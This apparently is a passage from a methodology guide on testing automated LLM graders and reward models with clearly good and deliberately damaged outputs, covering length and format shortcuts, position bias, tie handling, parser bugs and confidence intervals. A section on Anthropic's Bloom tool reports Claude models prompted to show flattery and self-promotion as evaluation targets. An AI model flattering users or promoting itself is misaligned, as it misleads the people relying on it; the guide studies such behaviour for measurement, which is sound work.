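They define a judge's invariance as the share of edits on which it meets the first condition, and its sensitivity as the share on which it meets the second. Neither is informative alone, because a judge that always returns the same verdict has an invariance of 100% and a sensitivity of 0%, while one that changes its verdict after every edit has the reverse. Averaging the two figures gives 50% for both judges, so a validator should report them separately. The earlier figures for seven judges, 94.5% and 31.9%, are their average invariance and sensitivity.

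The judges' sensitivity also varied with the type of edit. They changed their verdict for 44.5% of edits that strengthened a quantifier, such as "some" to "all", but for only 21.0% of edits that removed a hedge, such as "may reduce noise" to "reduces noise". These were small edits to single sentences, so the results do not show that judges would miss a reversed conclusion, but they do suggest that a test with only one type of damage could be misleading.

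### How many labels surface features can reproduce

Chen and colleagues also examined datasets that researchers use to validate judges and reward models. They trained three simple predictors on each dataset. The first used only the number of words, the second used ten counts, including punctuation marks, digits and hedging words, and the third used short sequences of characters. None had any evidence or source text to check claims against.

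Four of the five public datasets contain pairs, and the range of 55% to 67% given earlier comes from those four. The predictors reproduced 54.7% of the labels in RM-Bench and 62.4% in both RewardBench and RewardBench 2. They reproduced 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a benchmark of chatbot answers. Guessing would give 50%. The MT-Bench result is hard to interpret because people may like longer answers, and Chen and colleagues say they cannot separate this preference from a flaw in the dataset.

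RewardBench's designers tried to remove the length cue by requiring the preferred responses to be no longer than the rejected ones. This seems to have reversed the cue. Chen and colleagues found that always choosing the shorter response was right on 59.7% of the pairs.

The same predictors were right on 99.6% of pairs in a set of scientific claims whose labels depended only on how a model had generated each text. Extreme-contrast pairs may have the same problem, since their labels also come from how the validator made them. If one model writes all the good summaries and another writes all the damaged ones, a grader can tell them apart without using the source paper. A simple precaution is to have the same model damage one summary and reword the other without changing its content.

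### Check 1: match length and format

The first step is to remove the differences that the validator can control. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o produce nearly all of the right and wrong answers, each in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown such as headings and lists. A comparison within one style then depends much less on presentation.

For the hypothetical summary grader, both summaries in a pair should have the same format and about the same number of words. Chen and colleagues allowed their edits to change the length by at most 10%, which is a reasonable limit here too. Summaries with reversed conclusions or invented results can easily stay within that limit, but those with omitted findings can do so only if they include the replacement details mentioned earlier.

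Even a small difference in length can be a cue if the better summary is always longer or always shorter. In *JudgmentBench*, the lawyers preferred the higher level in 64.0% of pairs in the quarter with the smallest word-count differences, and in 65.7% in the quarter with the largest. Yang and colleagues suggest that people may respond more to which output is longer than to how much longer it is. The validator should therefore make the better summary slightly longer in half of the matched pairs and slightly shorter in the other half.

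A complete summary usually needs more words than an incomplete one, so forcing both to the same length makes the pair less natural. When thoroughness is one of the qualities being graded, some unmatched pairs are therefore worth keeping, as long as their results are reported separately.

### Check 2: reverse the shortcut in some pairs

Matched pairs show whether a grader can work without a shortcut, but not what it does when the shortcut favors the wrong output. Liu and colleagues tested this by pairing right and wrong answers in every combination of their three styles. "Hard" accuracy covers pairs in which the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, and "easy" accuracy covers pairs in which the right answer does. Leading reward models of 2024 averaged only 46.6% on the hard pairs, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing.

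High accuracy on reversed pairs is not enough either, because a grader can achieve it by being biased against elaborate answers. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) retrained a reward model on data reweighted to counteract the preference for length. The model's accuracy reached 72.0% on the hard pairs of RM-Bench, where the better answer is the plainer one, but fell to 46.3% on the easy pairs, where the better answer is more elaborate, apparently because the model had acquired this bias.

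In the summary test, the validator can start with 100 pairs of matched length. In 30 pairs, the validator adds accurate but minor details to the damaged summary, so that the good one is clearly shorter. In another 30, the validator adds such details to the good summary, so that it is clearly longer. The other 40 pairs stay as they are. An expert should rescore every lengthened summary, because the added details could have changed its quality. The table gives invented results for two graders on these pairs.

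| Pairs | Number | Grader X correct | Grader Y correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better summary longer | 30 | 29 (97%) | 24 (80%) |
| Lengths match | 40 | 34 (85%) | 30 (75%) |
| Better summary shorter | 30 | 15 (50%) | 24 (80%) |
| All | 100 | 78 (78%) | 78 (78%) |

Both graders have a pair accuracy of 78%. Grader X does very well when the better summary is longer, but no better than guessing when it is shorter. Grader Y makes more mistakes than X on the first two groups, but length does not seem to affect it. If the validator had made the better summary longer in all 100 pairs, X would have looked like the better grader, with about 97% against about 80% for Y.

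### Check 3: run a length-only baseline

A length-only baseline is a rule that always picks the longer output. It takes a few lines of code and no model calls, so there is little reason to omit it. The validator should also run the opposite rule, since RewardBench shows that a set can favour the shorter output. Similar rules can count headings, list items or words per sentence. Trained classifiers like those of Chen and colleagues need more data, and with only 100 pairs their results would be unstable.

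*Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) reports such a baseline for an evaluator trained to predict which of two replies people prefer. Always choosing the longer reply would be correct for 52.9% of the test pairs. The evaluator was about 12 percentage points more accurate, so length alone cannot explain its accuracy. The researchers add that this comparison does not measure how much the evaluator relies on length in other ways.

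A high baseline means the test cannot rule out that the grader uses length, though it does not prove that it does. If the baseline scores 90% on 100 pairs and the grader scores 92%, the most useful evidence is in the 10 pairs that the baseline gets wrong. A grader that gets 9 of them right is probably responding to something other than length, while one that gets 2 right probably is not. Ten pairs are too few for a firm conclusion, so it is better to rebalance the set until the baseline scores close to 50%.

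### Check 4: add edits that change style but not quality

In the last check, the validator changes only the style of a good output, so that the pair has no quality gap, and tests whether the grader prefers one version. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five judges 50 pairs in which the longer answer added elaboration but no new facts. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the longer answer minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one. It was 0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, 0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4.

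Soumik also cut 25 complete answers to about 40% of their length and had the judges compare the shortened versions with the originals. All five judges preferred the complete answer in at least 88% of these pairs. A program that always picked the longer answer would score 100%, so these pairs can separate judges that value completeness from judges that value length only when combined with the padded answers.

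Formatting had a larger effect than length. When judges compared the same content in Markdown and in plain prose, their bias towards Markdown ranged from 0.10 for GPT-4o to 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two human annotators compared 30 of the pairs and preferred Markdown 57% of the time on average, while four of the five judges preferred it in 73% to 97% of the same pairs. The difference is large, although there were only two annotators.

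Other studies disagree about how common a preference for length still is. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found a verbosity bias below 0.011 in all 21 judges it covered, but it used only one benchmark and one measure, and it includes a warning against generalising. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), which tested judges that handle images as well as text, found that some strongly favour a wordier answer with the same meaning. The studies used different measures, so their figures are not directly comparable, and a validator has to test each grader on the task it will be used for.

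Style edits need a human check too, because padding can change the meaning. When Chen and colleagues had a model pad scientific sentences, it added phrases such as "as is well known", which add claims. For 67.4% of 46 padded sentences, most annotators judged that one version claimed more than the other. A filter that rejected such phrases reduced this share to 10.9%, but one annotator in three still objected to many of the added explanations. Changes to formatting, formality and word order were much safer, with agreement of at least 97%.

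For the summary grader, the validator could take 20 good summaries and turn each into a bulleted list with the same content. A pairwise grader should call these pairs ties, or choose each format about equally often if ties are not allowed. A pointwise grader should give both versions about the same score. The validator can then turn the damaged summary into bullets in some of the extreme-contrast pairs and leave the good one in prose. If the grader now rates the summary with the reversed conclusion higher, its earlier correct verdicts on those papers depended on the format.

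## Running the test and working out what a pass shows

A validator with 100 well-matched pairs can still get a misleading result by always showing the good summary first, rewording the prompt halfway through, or leaving out verdicts that are hard to interpret. These mistakes are much easier to avoid if the validator decides on the procedure before running the grader on any of the pairs.

### The settings to fix first

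A change to the prompt, the rubric or the scoring scale can change an automated grader's verdicts even if the model stays the same, so a result for one set-up is weak evidence about another. The validator should record the exact model version, the company that serves it, the prompt and rubric, the temperature, the reasoning setting, the limit on output length, and the parser (the code that extracts the verdict from the model's reply).

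Most of these items appear in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include Japan, Britain and the United States. According to the guide, two companies can serve the same model with noticeably different capabilities, and outputs vary somewhat even at temperature zero.

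A new model version can change a grader's scores substantially. *LLM Judges as Raters* compared five older models with their successors on the same essays and found that the average score shifted every time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the essays an average of 133 points out of 1,000 lower than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. Rescoring 20 fixed essays would have detected each of four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time, but detecting the smallest shift, of 19 points, would have required about 100 essays. A validator can keep a similar fixed set and rescore it whenever the provider might have changed the model.

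The scoring scale affects how often a grader produces ties. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) had three judges score 15,406 chatbot responses in several formats. With an accept-or-reject verdict, two randomly chosen responses got the same score 50% to 58% of the time. On a scale from 0 to 100, they tied 10% to 14% of the time, although the judges used only 33 to 37 of the 101 values. Pairs of clearly different quality should tie less often than random pairs, but the validator should still run the test on the scale the grader will use in practice.

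### The pass mark

The validator should write down the pass mark and the rule for calculating the score before the run. Otherwise, they might see a result of 93 out of 100 and then decide that 90 was good enough.

The pass mark should be close to 100%, because people rarely disagree about extreme-contrast pairs. As a rough human benchmark, *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) surveyed 310 online workers and included two obvious pairs, each with a top-ranked argument and a deliberately degraded one. Both pairs were judged correctly by 94.2% of the workers, or about 97% per pair if the errors were independent. Some workers were probably not paying attention, so a good grader should do at least as well.

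Suppose the summary grader must judge at least 96 of 100 pairs correctly to pass. Its chance of passing depends on its true accuracy, meaning its accuracy over an unlimited supply of similar pairs.

| True pair accuracy | Chance of at least 96 correct out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 99% | 99.7% |
| 95% | 44% |
| 90% | 2% |

A grader that is 99% accurate rarely misses this mark, and one that is 90% accurate rarely reaches it. A grader that is 95% accurate has about an even chance of passing, and only more pairs would make its result more reliable. The validator may also want a limit for each kind of damage, such as no more than two errors on the 30 reversed conclusions, because four errors on the same kind are more worrying than four spread over all four kinds.

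The pass mark also has to be achievable. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (Asjad, 2026) planned a test on five matched pairs that required a p-value below 0.05. With five pairs, that test can't produce a p-value below 0.0625, so no result could have passed.

### Hiding the source of each output

The prompt should call the two outputs A and B and leave out model names, file names and labels such as "original". The outputs themselves can also contain clues. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) gave judges pairs of answers that had equivalent content, but only one answer in each pair displayed citations. On one set of questions, GPT-5.5 chose the answer with citations 85.8% of the time, while a Claude model and a DeepSeek model chose it about half the time. If only the good summaries end with a reference to the paper, the validator should remove it or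 add it to the damaged ones.

### Position bias

Position bias is a tendency to prefer an output because of its position in the prompt. In the extreme case, a judge always answers "A". This judge scores 100% if the validator always puts the better output first, but 50% if the validator shows every pair in both orders. *JudgeSense* (2026) confirmed the 50% result by running an always-"A" rule as a control.

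Random ordering would also bring the always-"A" judge down to about 50%, but showing each pair in both orders reveals which verdicts depended on position. This takes one extra call per pair. Repeating a call in the same order wouldn't reveal the bias, because the judge would mostly repeat its verdict. In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026), repeated calls at temperature zero disagreed on only 0.2% to 0.6% of pairs.

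Some judges often change their verdict when the order of the two answers is swapped. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) swapped the order in 1,120 pairs and found inconsistent verdicts in 25% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44% for Qwen 3 4B and 76% for Llama 3 8B. These are small models, and the pairs were not chosen to be clearly different in quality.

Gondara and colleagues separate a judge's preference for an output from its preference for a position. Their judges gave verdicts from +2 (A is much better) to −2 (B is much better). Let q be the preference for one particular output and b the bias towards position A. The verdict is then

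v₁ = q + b when that output is in position A

v₂ = −q + b when it is in position B

so q = (v₁ − v₂)/2 and b = (v₁ + v₂)/2. Suppose a judge gives +2 when the good summary is in position A, and 0 when it is in position B. Then q and b are both 1, which means that the judge favours the good summary and position A equally strongly. In 500 comparisons per judge, the average b was −0.33 for both DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.5 9B, which leaned towards position B, and +0.89 for Nemotron 3 Nano 30B, which leaned towards A.

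A judge's position bias on one task is a poor guide to its bias on another. When Claude Haiku 4.5 judged chatbot answers in *Reliability without Validity*, the first answer's win rate was only 4.1 percentage points from 50%. *BayesJudge* (2026) tested the same model on news summaries and found 908 pairs in which the verdict depended on the order. In 794 of those pairs, the model chose whichever summary came second, and in one it chose whichever came first. The prompts also differed, so the task may not be the only reason for the different results. Each pair still needs to be judged in both orders, even if a published benchmark found little position bias.

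### Ties, split verdicts and unreadable replies

When a grader judges each pair in both orders, some pairs will produce contradictory verdicts. Gondara and colleagues gave half a point whenever the two orders did not produce the same winner, and *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) picked a winner at random. A validator could also leave such pairs out or count them as wrong. The choice can decide whether a grader passes. If a grader is right in both orders on 90 of 100 pairs, wrong in both on 2, and contradicts itself on 8, it scores 94% when contradictions earn half a point, about 98% when they are left out, and 90% when they count as wrong.

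| Treatment of the 8 contradictory pairs | Calculation | Pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 90/100 | 90% |
| Give half a point each | 94/100 | 94% |
| Pick a winner at random | 94/100 on average | about 94% |
| Leave them out | 90/92 | 98% |

With a pass mark of 96%, this judge passes only if the validator leaves out the contradictory pairs. Leaving them out can hide a serious problem. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) treated contradictory verdicts on search results as ties and found that these ties made up about 24% to 45% of all comparisons. The judges were accurate on the rest, so reporting only that accuracy would have made them look much better than they were.

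For extreme-contrast pairs, it is best to count a pair as wrong if the judge's verdict changes when the order is swapped, since order should not matter when the quality gap is large. Verdicts of "tie" should count as wrong for the same reason. Under this rule, the expected score for a judge that guesses independently on each call falls to 25%, and a judge that always answers "A" scores 0%.

Some replies contain no verdict that the parser can read, perhaps because the model refused or reached its output limit. A reasonable rule is to repeat the call once and count a second unreadable reply as wrong. The validator should also report the share of replies that were parsed. Gondara and colleagues parsed at least 99.8% of replies for every judge and format they tested, so a much lower share probably points to a fault in the prompt or the code. Reading 20 or 30 replies next to the parsed verdicts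 will usually reveal the fault.

### Identical-pair controls

An identical-pair control presents the same output twice, so the only correct verdict is a tie. Any other verdict must come from position or chance. Gondara and colleagues ran 4,000 of these comparisons per judge. Qwen returned a tie in 99.6% of them and DeepSeek in 95.8%, but Nemotron in only 42.3%. Nemotron's average verdict was +0.92 towards position A, very close to the +0.89 bias from the two-order calculation.

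Qwen and DeepSeek did well on identical pairs even though both favoured position B when the outputs differed. A judge may detect that two texts are the same, so this control can miss a position bias and cannot replace swapping the order. Pairs with the same content in different words or formats are harder to recognise. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) points out that a false preference on such pairs can depend on the content as well as the position.

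For the summary grader, 20 identical pairs would be enough to reveal a problem as large as Nemotron's. Ten could use good summaries and ten damaged ones. The validator should consider these results alongside those from the main pairs, because a judge that calls everything a tie gets all the identical pairs right and all the others wrong. If the prompt does not allow ties, the judge should choose A in about half of the identical pairs. For a pointwise grader, the equivalent control is to score the same output twice. The two scores should differ by far less than the scores of a good and a damaged summary.

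### Separate pairs for tuning the prompt

Validators often revise a grader's prompt after seeing its first mistakes. If they then report accuracy on the same pairs, the figure will be too high, because they chose the wording partly to fit those pairs. The International Network's guide calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in a closely related task, adjusting a test to bring out a model's full abilities. As a starting point, the guide suggests using 70% to 80% of the items for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final result.

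That split would leave only 20 to 30 of the 100 summary pairs for the final result, which is too few. A better plan is to make about 20 more pairs for tuning and keep all 100 for the test. The tuning pairs should come from papers not used in the test, since two pairs from one paper may share a good summary. A validator who changes the prompt after seeing the test results needs new test pairs.

### Graders that score one output at a time

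Pointwise graders have no position bias because each prompt contains only one output. The validator can compare the scores for good outputs with those for damaged ones using pair accuracy and two other statistics.

- The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen good output scores higher than a randomly chosen damaged one from any task, with ties counting as half. The ROC curve shows what share of the good outputs and what share of the damaged ones would pass at each possible cut-off score.
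- The standardized mean difference is the average score of the good outputs minus that of the damaged ones, divided by the standard deviation of the scores within each group.

The three statistics can give very different impressions of the same scores. Suppose the summary grader scores good and damaged summaries of three papers as follows.

| Paper | Good summary | Damaged summary |
|---|---|---|
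| 1 | 9 | 8 |
| 2 | 7 | 6 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 |

Pair accuracy is 100%, since the good summary of each paper scores higher than the damaged one. The AUC is 0.67, because a good summary scores higher in 6 of the 9 combinations of a good and a damaged summary. For example, the damaged summary of paper 1 scores higher than the good summary of paper 2. The standardized mean difference is 1/2, or 0.5, which researchers would usually call moderate.

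Scores for different papers are not comparable here, and pair accuracy does not show this. The problem is harmless in best-of-N selection, where all the outputs answer the same prompt, but filtering training data with a single cut-off requires comparable scores. AUC is the better guide for a grader used that way, although a low AUC does not show whether the grader confuses good outputs with bad ones or is just harsher on some tasks than others. Neither statistic measures how far apart the scores are.

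The standardized mean difference can hide complete failures. If a grader gives the good summary a 9 and the damaged one a 3 in 90 pairs, and does the reverse in the other 10, the difference is about 2.7, which is very large. Yet the damage in all 10 failures could be a reversed conclusion. Pair accuracy is therefore the best main result, with the other two measures as supplements.

A model that gives many ties as a pointwise grader may still be able to tell the outputs apart when it compares them directly. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 scored responses from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, and 67% of pairs of responses to the same prompt tied. When GPT-5 compared the tied responses directly, it picked the better one 78.5% of the time.

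### How precise the result is

A test uses only a sample of the pairs the validator could have made, so its result needs a confidence interval. The usual formula is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed accuracy on n pairs. For 97 correct pairs out of 100, it gives 93.7% to 100.3%, although accuracy cannot exceed 100%. For a perfect score, it gives an interval of zero width, as if the grader could never make a mistake.

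Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested this formula on simulated results. With 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and it did worse on smaller tests. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, whose limits are

[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.97 and n = 100, the Wilson interval runs from about 91.5% to 99.0%. The result is therefore compatible with a grader that gets one obvious pair in 12 wrong.

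For a perfect score, the simplest calculation is to find the accuracy, a, at which a grader would get that score only 5% of the time. For 28 correct pairs out of 28, solving a²⁸ = 0.05 gives a one-sided 95% lower bound of about 90%. A lower bound of 95% requires 59 pairs without an error, and one of 99% requires 299. Even if the grader gets all 30 reversed conclusions in the summary test right, the test can therefore show only that its accuracy on that kind of damage is at least about 90%.

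These calculations assume that observations are independent. Verdicts on the two orders of one pair are not, because a judge that misses the error in one order will probably miss it in the other. Treating 194 correct verdicts out of 200 as independent gives an interval of 93.6% to 98.6%, which is too narrow. The strict rule avoids this by producing one result per pair.

The summary test's results may also be dependent because its 100 pairs come from only 50 papers. If a paper is hard to understand, the grader may fail on both of its pairs. For 96 correct pairs out of 100, the Wilson interval is 90.2% to 98.4% if the pairs are independent. In the worst case, both pairs from a paper always have the same result, so the test has only 50 independent observations and the interval widens to 86.5% to 98.9%. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), a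 study of how models play games, had many repeated trials per condition, and its intervals typically became about four times as wide after accounting for this kind of dependence.

A cluster bootstrap can allow for the correlation between pairs from the same paper. It draws papers at random with replacement many times and recalculates the accuracy each time. It does not work for a perfect score, because every sample would also be perfect. Using one pair per paper avoids the correlation but requires twice as many papers.

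Kappa, the measure of agreement corrected for chance, adds little to accuracy in this test, though *Reliability without Validity* recommends reporting both. When each pair appears in both orders and ties are not allowed, kappa is twice the share of correct verdicts minus 1, so 97% accuracy gives a kappa of 0.94. If the better output always came first, kappa would be 0 for any grader that made even one mistake. The same effect appears in *PairPref* (2026), where one annotator accepted all 200 pairs and another accepted 199, and kappa was 0.

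### How much a pass should change the odds

Suppose a grader could be one of three types. A fine grader can tell even close pairs apart, a coarse grader notices only gross errors, and a broken grader does not respond to quality. The validator considers the three types equally likely before the test and assumes they pass it with probabilities of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.05, respectively. To apply Bayes' rule after a pass, the validator multiplies each type's starting probability by its chance of passing, then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

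| Type of grader | Chance of passing | Probability before the test | Probability after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | 0.99 | 33.3% | 49.7% |
| Coarse | 0.95 | 33.3% | 47.7% |
| Broken | 0.05 | 33.3% | 2.5% |

A fine grader is about 20 times as likely to pass as a broken one (0.99/0.05), but only about 1.04 times as likely as a coarse one (0.99/0.95). After a pass, the validator can be fairly confident that the grader is not broken, but has learned almost nothing about whether it is fine or coarse.

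Adding pairs with an obvious difference in quality would hardly help with that question, because it would take 73 independent passes to favour fine graders over coarse ones by 20 to 1. Pairs closer in quality are far more efficient. If fine graders passed a harder test 90% of the time and coarse graders 30%, one pass would favour fine over coarse by 3 to 1.

The probabilities of passing are assumptions, and the 0.05 for broken graders is the most doubtful. A grader that guesses would almost never get 96 pairs out of 100 right, so this figure depends on how many broken graders pass by using a shortcut.

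### What correct ordering leaves untested

A grader can put every pair in the right order and still give scores that are much too high or too low. Subtracting 200 points from every score doesn't change the pair accuracy, the AUC or the standardized mean difference. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, 12 models scored 977 Brazilian practice essays from 0 to 1,000. Llama 3.3 70B averaged 30 points above the human scores and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 points below, a difference of 219 points, even though their correlations with the human scores were similar (0.50 and 0.53).

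The human scores came from websites that mark practice essays, so they may not be the right standard. But the 219-point gap is between two models that scored the same essays, so it doesn't depend on that standard. With a pass mark of 600 points, 56% of all the essays passed by the human scores but failed with Amazon's Nova Lite, one of the harsher models. Correcting Nova Lite's average with 100 human-scored essays reduced this to 10%, but another 16% then passed with Nova Lite although they failed by the human scores. A grader whose scores have consequences on their own therefore needs a comparison with human scores on ordinary outputs as well as a test on pairs.

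The size of the difference between two scores can also be wrong. Asjad studied decompiled code, which is source code that a program reconstructs from compiled software. Because this code is hard to read, Asjad had a language model improve it. A judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, and one human then rated the usefulness of 20 raw and improved versions from 1 to 5. The judge's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the human's, and both usually preferred the improved version.

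| Rater | Raw code | Improved code | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.00 | 4.25 | 1.25 |
| Judge | 1.30 | 4.75 | 3.45 |

The judge's difference was 2.8 times as large as the human's, mostly because the judge gave the raw code much lower ratings. The evidence is weak because it comes from one volunteer who had no experience with this kind of code and gave the same rating only 25% of the time when some pairs were repeated. Asjad accepts that the human could have been wrong. Still, a test of ordering could not have detected the disagreement, and a developer who relied on the judge would have reported a much larger improvement than one who relied on the human.

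Correct ordering of obvious pairs also does not rule out position bias on other pairs. In the earlier formula, a judge gets a pair right in both orders whenever its preference for the better output, q, is larger than its position bias, b. A large quality gap tends to make q large, so the bias may only affect verdicts on closer pairs. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that inconsistency depends on the gap.

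A judge that gives stable verdicts can still have a large position bias. *Reliability without Validity* measured repeat reliability and position bias in 16 of its 21 judges. Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeat reliability, at 0.992, so a validator who only repeated the calls would have ranked it first. But its position bias was 19.2 percentage points, measured as the distance of the first answer's win rate from 50%. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and a bias of 12.5 points. These were the only two judges with a reliability above 0.95 and a bias above 10 points, so the combination is not typical.

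## What to conclude when a grader fails obvious pairs

Suppose the summary grader gets 88 of its 100 pairs right, and the pass mark is 96. The 12 failures may come from the grader itself, the pairs, the code that reads the verdicts, or the instructions in the prompt. Most failures of this kind have one of seven causes.

| Possible cause | Check |
|---|---|
| The pair has no real quality gap | Someone who has not seen the verdict scores both outputs |
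| The label is wrong | The same person picks the better output without seeing the label |
| The code misread the verdict | Compare the grader's full reply with the recorded verdict |
| The rubric omits the difference | A person scores the pair with the same rubric |
| Scores crowd at the top of the scale | Count ties separately from reversed verdicts |
| The grader lacks the knowledge | Add the missing fact to the prompt and run the pair again |
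| The grader rewards empty or generic text | Pair good outputs with text that would fit any task |

One test can contain several of these causes, so the validator has to read each failure. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) did this for Jev, a grader that looks for alignment failures in other models. On two benchmarks, SycophancyEval and AbstentionBench, all eight apparent errors that the researchers read came from the labels or the scoring. On a third, LLM-Uncertainty-Bench, all four they read were Jev's own mistakes, because it had the same wrong answer as the model it was grading.

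### Bloom and the behaviour with no gap

Bloom, which Anthropic released in December 2025, measures how often a model shows a particular behaviour. One model invents scenarios that might elicit the behaviour, another plays the user in a conversation with the model under test, and a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for its presence.

In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) validated the tool on ten behaviours, including flattery, defending the moral worth of inanimate objects, and self-promotion. For each one, they wrote a system prompt (standing instructions given before the conversation) that made a Claude model behave that way, and compared this altered model with the ordinary one. They ran 50 conversations with each version and repeated the experiment three times. They hid the system prompt from the judge and from the model playing the user, so neither could identify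 the altered model from its instructions. A conversation counted as showing the behaviour if it scored at least 7 out of 10.

Bloom separated the altered model from the ordinary one for nine of the ten behaviours. The altered model defended objects in about 70% of conversations, for example, and the ordinary one in almost none. The exception was self-promotion. In a chart from Anthropic, the rate is about 65% for the ordinary model and 57% for the altered one when Bloom had example transcripts to work from. With 150 conversations per version, a difference of 8 points could easily be chance. Gupta and colleagues then read the transcripts and found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the altered one, so there was no gap to detect. They knew which result they were trying to explain, so a blind reading would have been stronger evidence.

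This experiment tests the whole pipeline, not just the judge. In another run, Gupta and colleagues kept Claude Opus 4.1 as the judge and changed the model that played the user. For one behaviour, a tone that grows more upbeat during the conversation, the altered and ordinary models differed by about 6 points with most of the simulated users, but by only about 1 point when GPT-5 played the user. Someone who saw only the second result might have blamed the judge, even though the conversations had hardly brought out the behaviour.

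Gupta and colleagues therefore checked the judge separately. They scored 40 transcripts covering 12 behaviours by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest Spearman correlation with the human scores, at 0.86, where 1 means both sets of scores rank the transcripts in the same order. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was second at 0.75, and GPT-OSS-120B was last at 0.23. Claude Opus 4.1 agreed with the human scores most consistently at the bottom and top of the scale, which is reassuring for a measure that depends on a cut-off of 7. But 40 transcripts is a small sample, and the researchers had refined the judge's prompt partly by studying the mistakes of the two models that came out best.

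### Wrong labels

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* includes a clear example of a wrong label. The correct answer to a simple question was "no", but the dataset gave that answer a score of 2 and a jumble of unrelated questions a 4.

*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) traced several wrong labels in the hard chat pairs of RewardBench to how the designers built the pairs. In one set, an answer counted as better if it was on the right topic, even if vague or made up. For a question about 3D prints that come loose, the answer labeled better was filler, while the other gave usable advice. In another set, the labels came from GPT-4's scores, and a longer answer was labeled better even though it reversed a fact. The audit flagged 8 of the 45 pairs in that set. In a third set, a model had rewritten the instruction so that one answer would no longer fit,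 but sometimes both answers were still reasonable, so neither was clearly better.

Rechecking labels with another model has the same weakness as certifying quality gaps with one, because models disagree about what counts as an error. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) flagged 450 of the 8,552 test pairs in HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences, and Gemini 3.1 Pro confirmed 191 label errors. When Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8 also checked the same pairs, at least two of the three models agreed on only 118 errors, and all three agreed on only 38. The models differed mainly in how strict they were about calling a label wrong. For the summary test, an expert who has read the paper being summarized should decide whether a label is wrong.

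### Misread verdicts

Parsing bugs can make a grader look very bad or very good. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), a judge marked a small model's answers to trivia questions. The first run recorded 190 verdicts of "correct", 10 of "retracted" and none of "incorrect". The researchers knew this was impossible because they had already read some of the model's wrong answers. Their parser searched each of the judge's replies for "CORRECT" first, and that word also appears inside "INCORRECT". In a test on pairs, the same bug would score every pair as a tie.

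Counting each type of verdict would reveal that bug, but other faults affect only some of the replies. In a pilot for *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), about 24% of one judge's verdicts were unreadable because of a fault in how it generated replies. Forcing the judges to reply in a fixed format raised the share of valid verdicts to at least 99.8%. The parser also has to suit the model. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that a pattern-matching parser failed on 98.7% of one small model's answers to a set of science questions, but on almost none of several other models' answers.

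Unreadable verdicts also tend to cluster. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) had a judge mark 210 answers to 15 science questions, 14 per question. Thirty of the verdicts were unreadable, all on answers to just three questions. Two of those questions had no readable verdicts at all, so the results covered only 13 questions. If the unreadable replies in the summary test all concern long papers, leaving them out would turn it into a test on short papers.

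A grader's reasoning and its final verdict sometimes disagree, and the score then depends on which one the scoring code reads. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (2026) used pairs of functions, one with a security flaw and one without. For most models, the results were almost the same whether the verdict came from the last line or from a judge that had read the whole analysis. But one modified model wrote "vulnerable" on the last line for both functions in 99% of pairs. It got 0.6% of pairs right when scored by that line, and 16% to 18% when judges read the full text. Which part of the reply to score should therefore also be decided before the run.

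### A rubric that omits the difference

If the summary grader's rubric mentions only clarity and tone, the grader can follow it exactly and still give full marks to a summary with a reversed conclusion. The best check is to have a person score the failed pairs with the same rubric. If that person gives both summaries in a pair the same score, the rubric is at fault.

In *Enabling Multi-Agent Systems as Learning Designers* (2025), a judge scored classroom activities from several AI systems, and the systems' scores differed by less than 7% of the scale. On criteria such as inclusivity, every system scored near the maximum. Expert teachers saw clearer differences when they commented in their own words, but their numerical ratings were as inconclusive as the judge's, which suggests that replacing the judge would not have helped much.

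A grader can also misapply a criterion that is in the rubric. In *Preserving What Matters* (Fahimi, Pottanigari and colleagues, 2026), a judge scored summaries for hallucination, meaning content that the source does not support. Summaries of single documents scored close to 10 out of 10, but the average fell by about 5 points when the models had to summarise several related documents in 100 words. Fahimi and colleagues attribute the drop to the judge treating omitted details as invented ones, though they did not isolate the cause experimentally. A rubric for summaries should still clearly state the difference between leaving something out and making something up.

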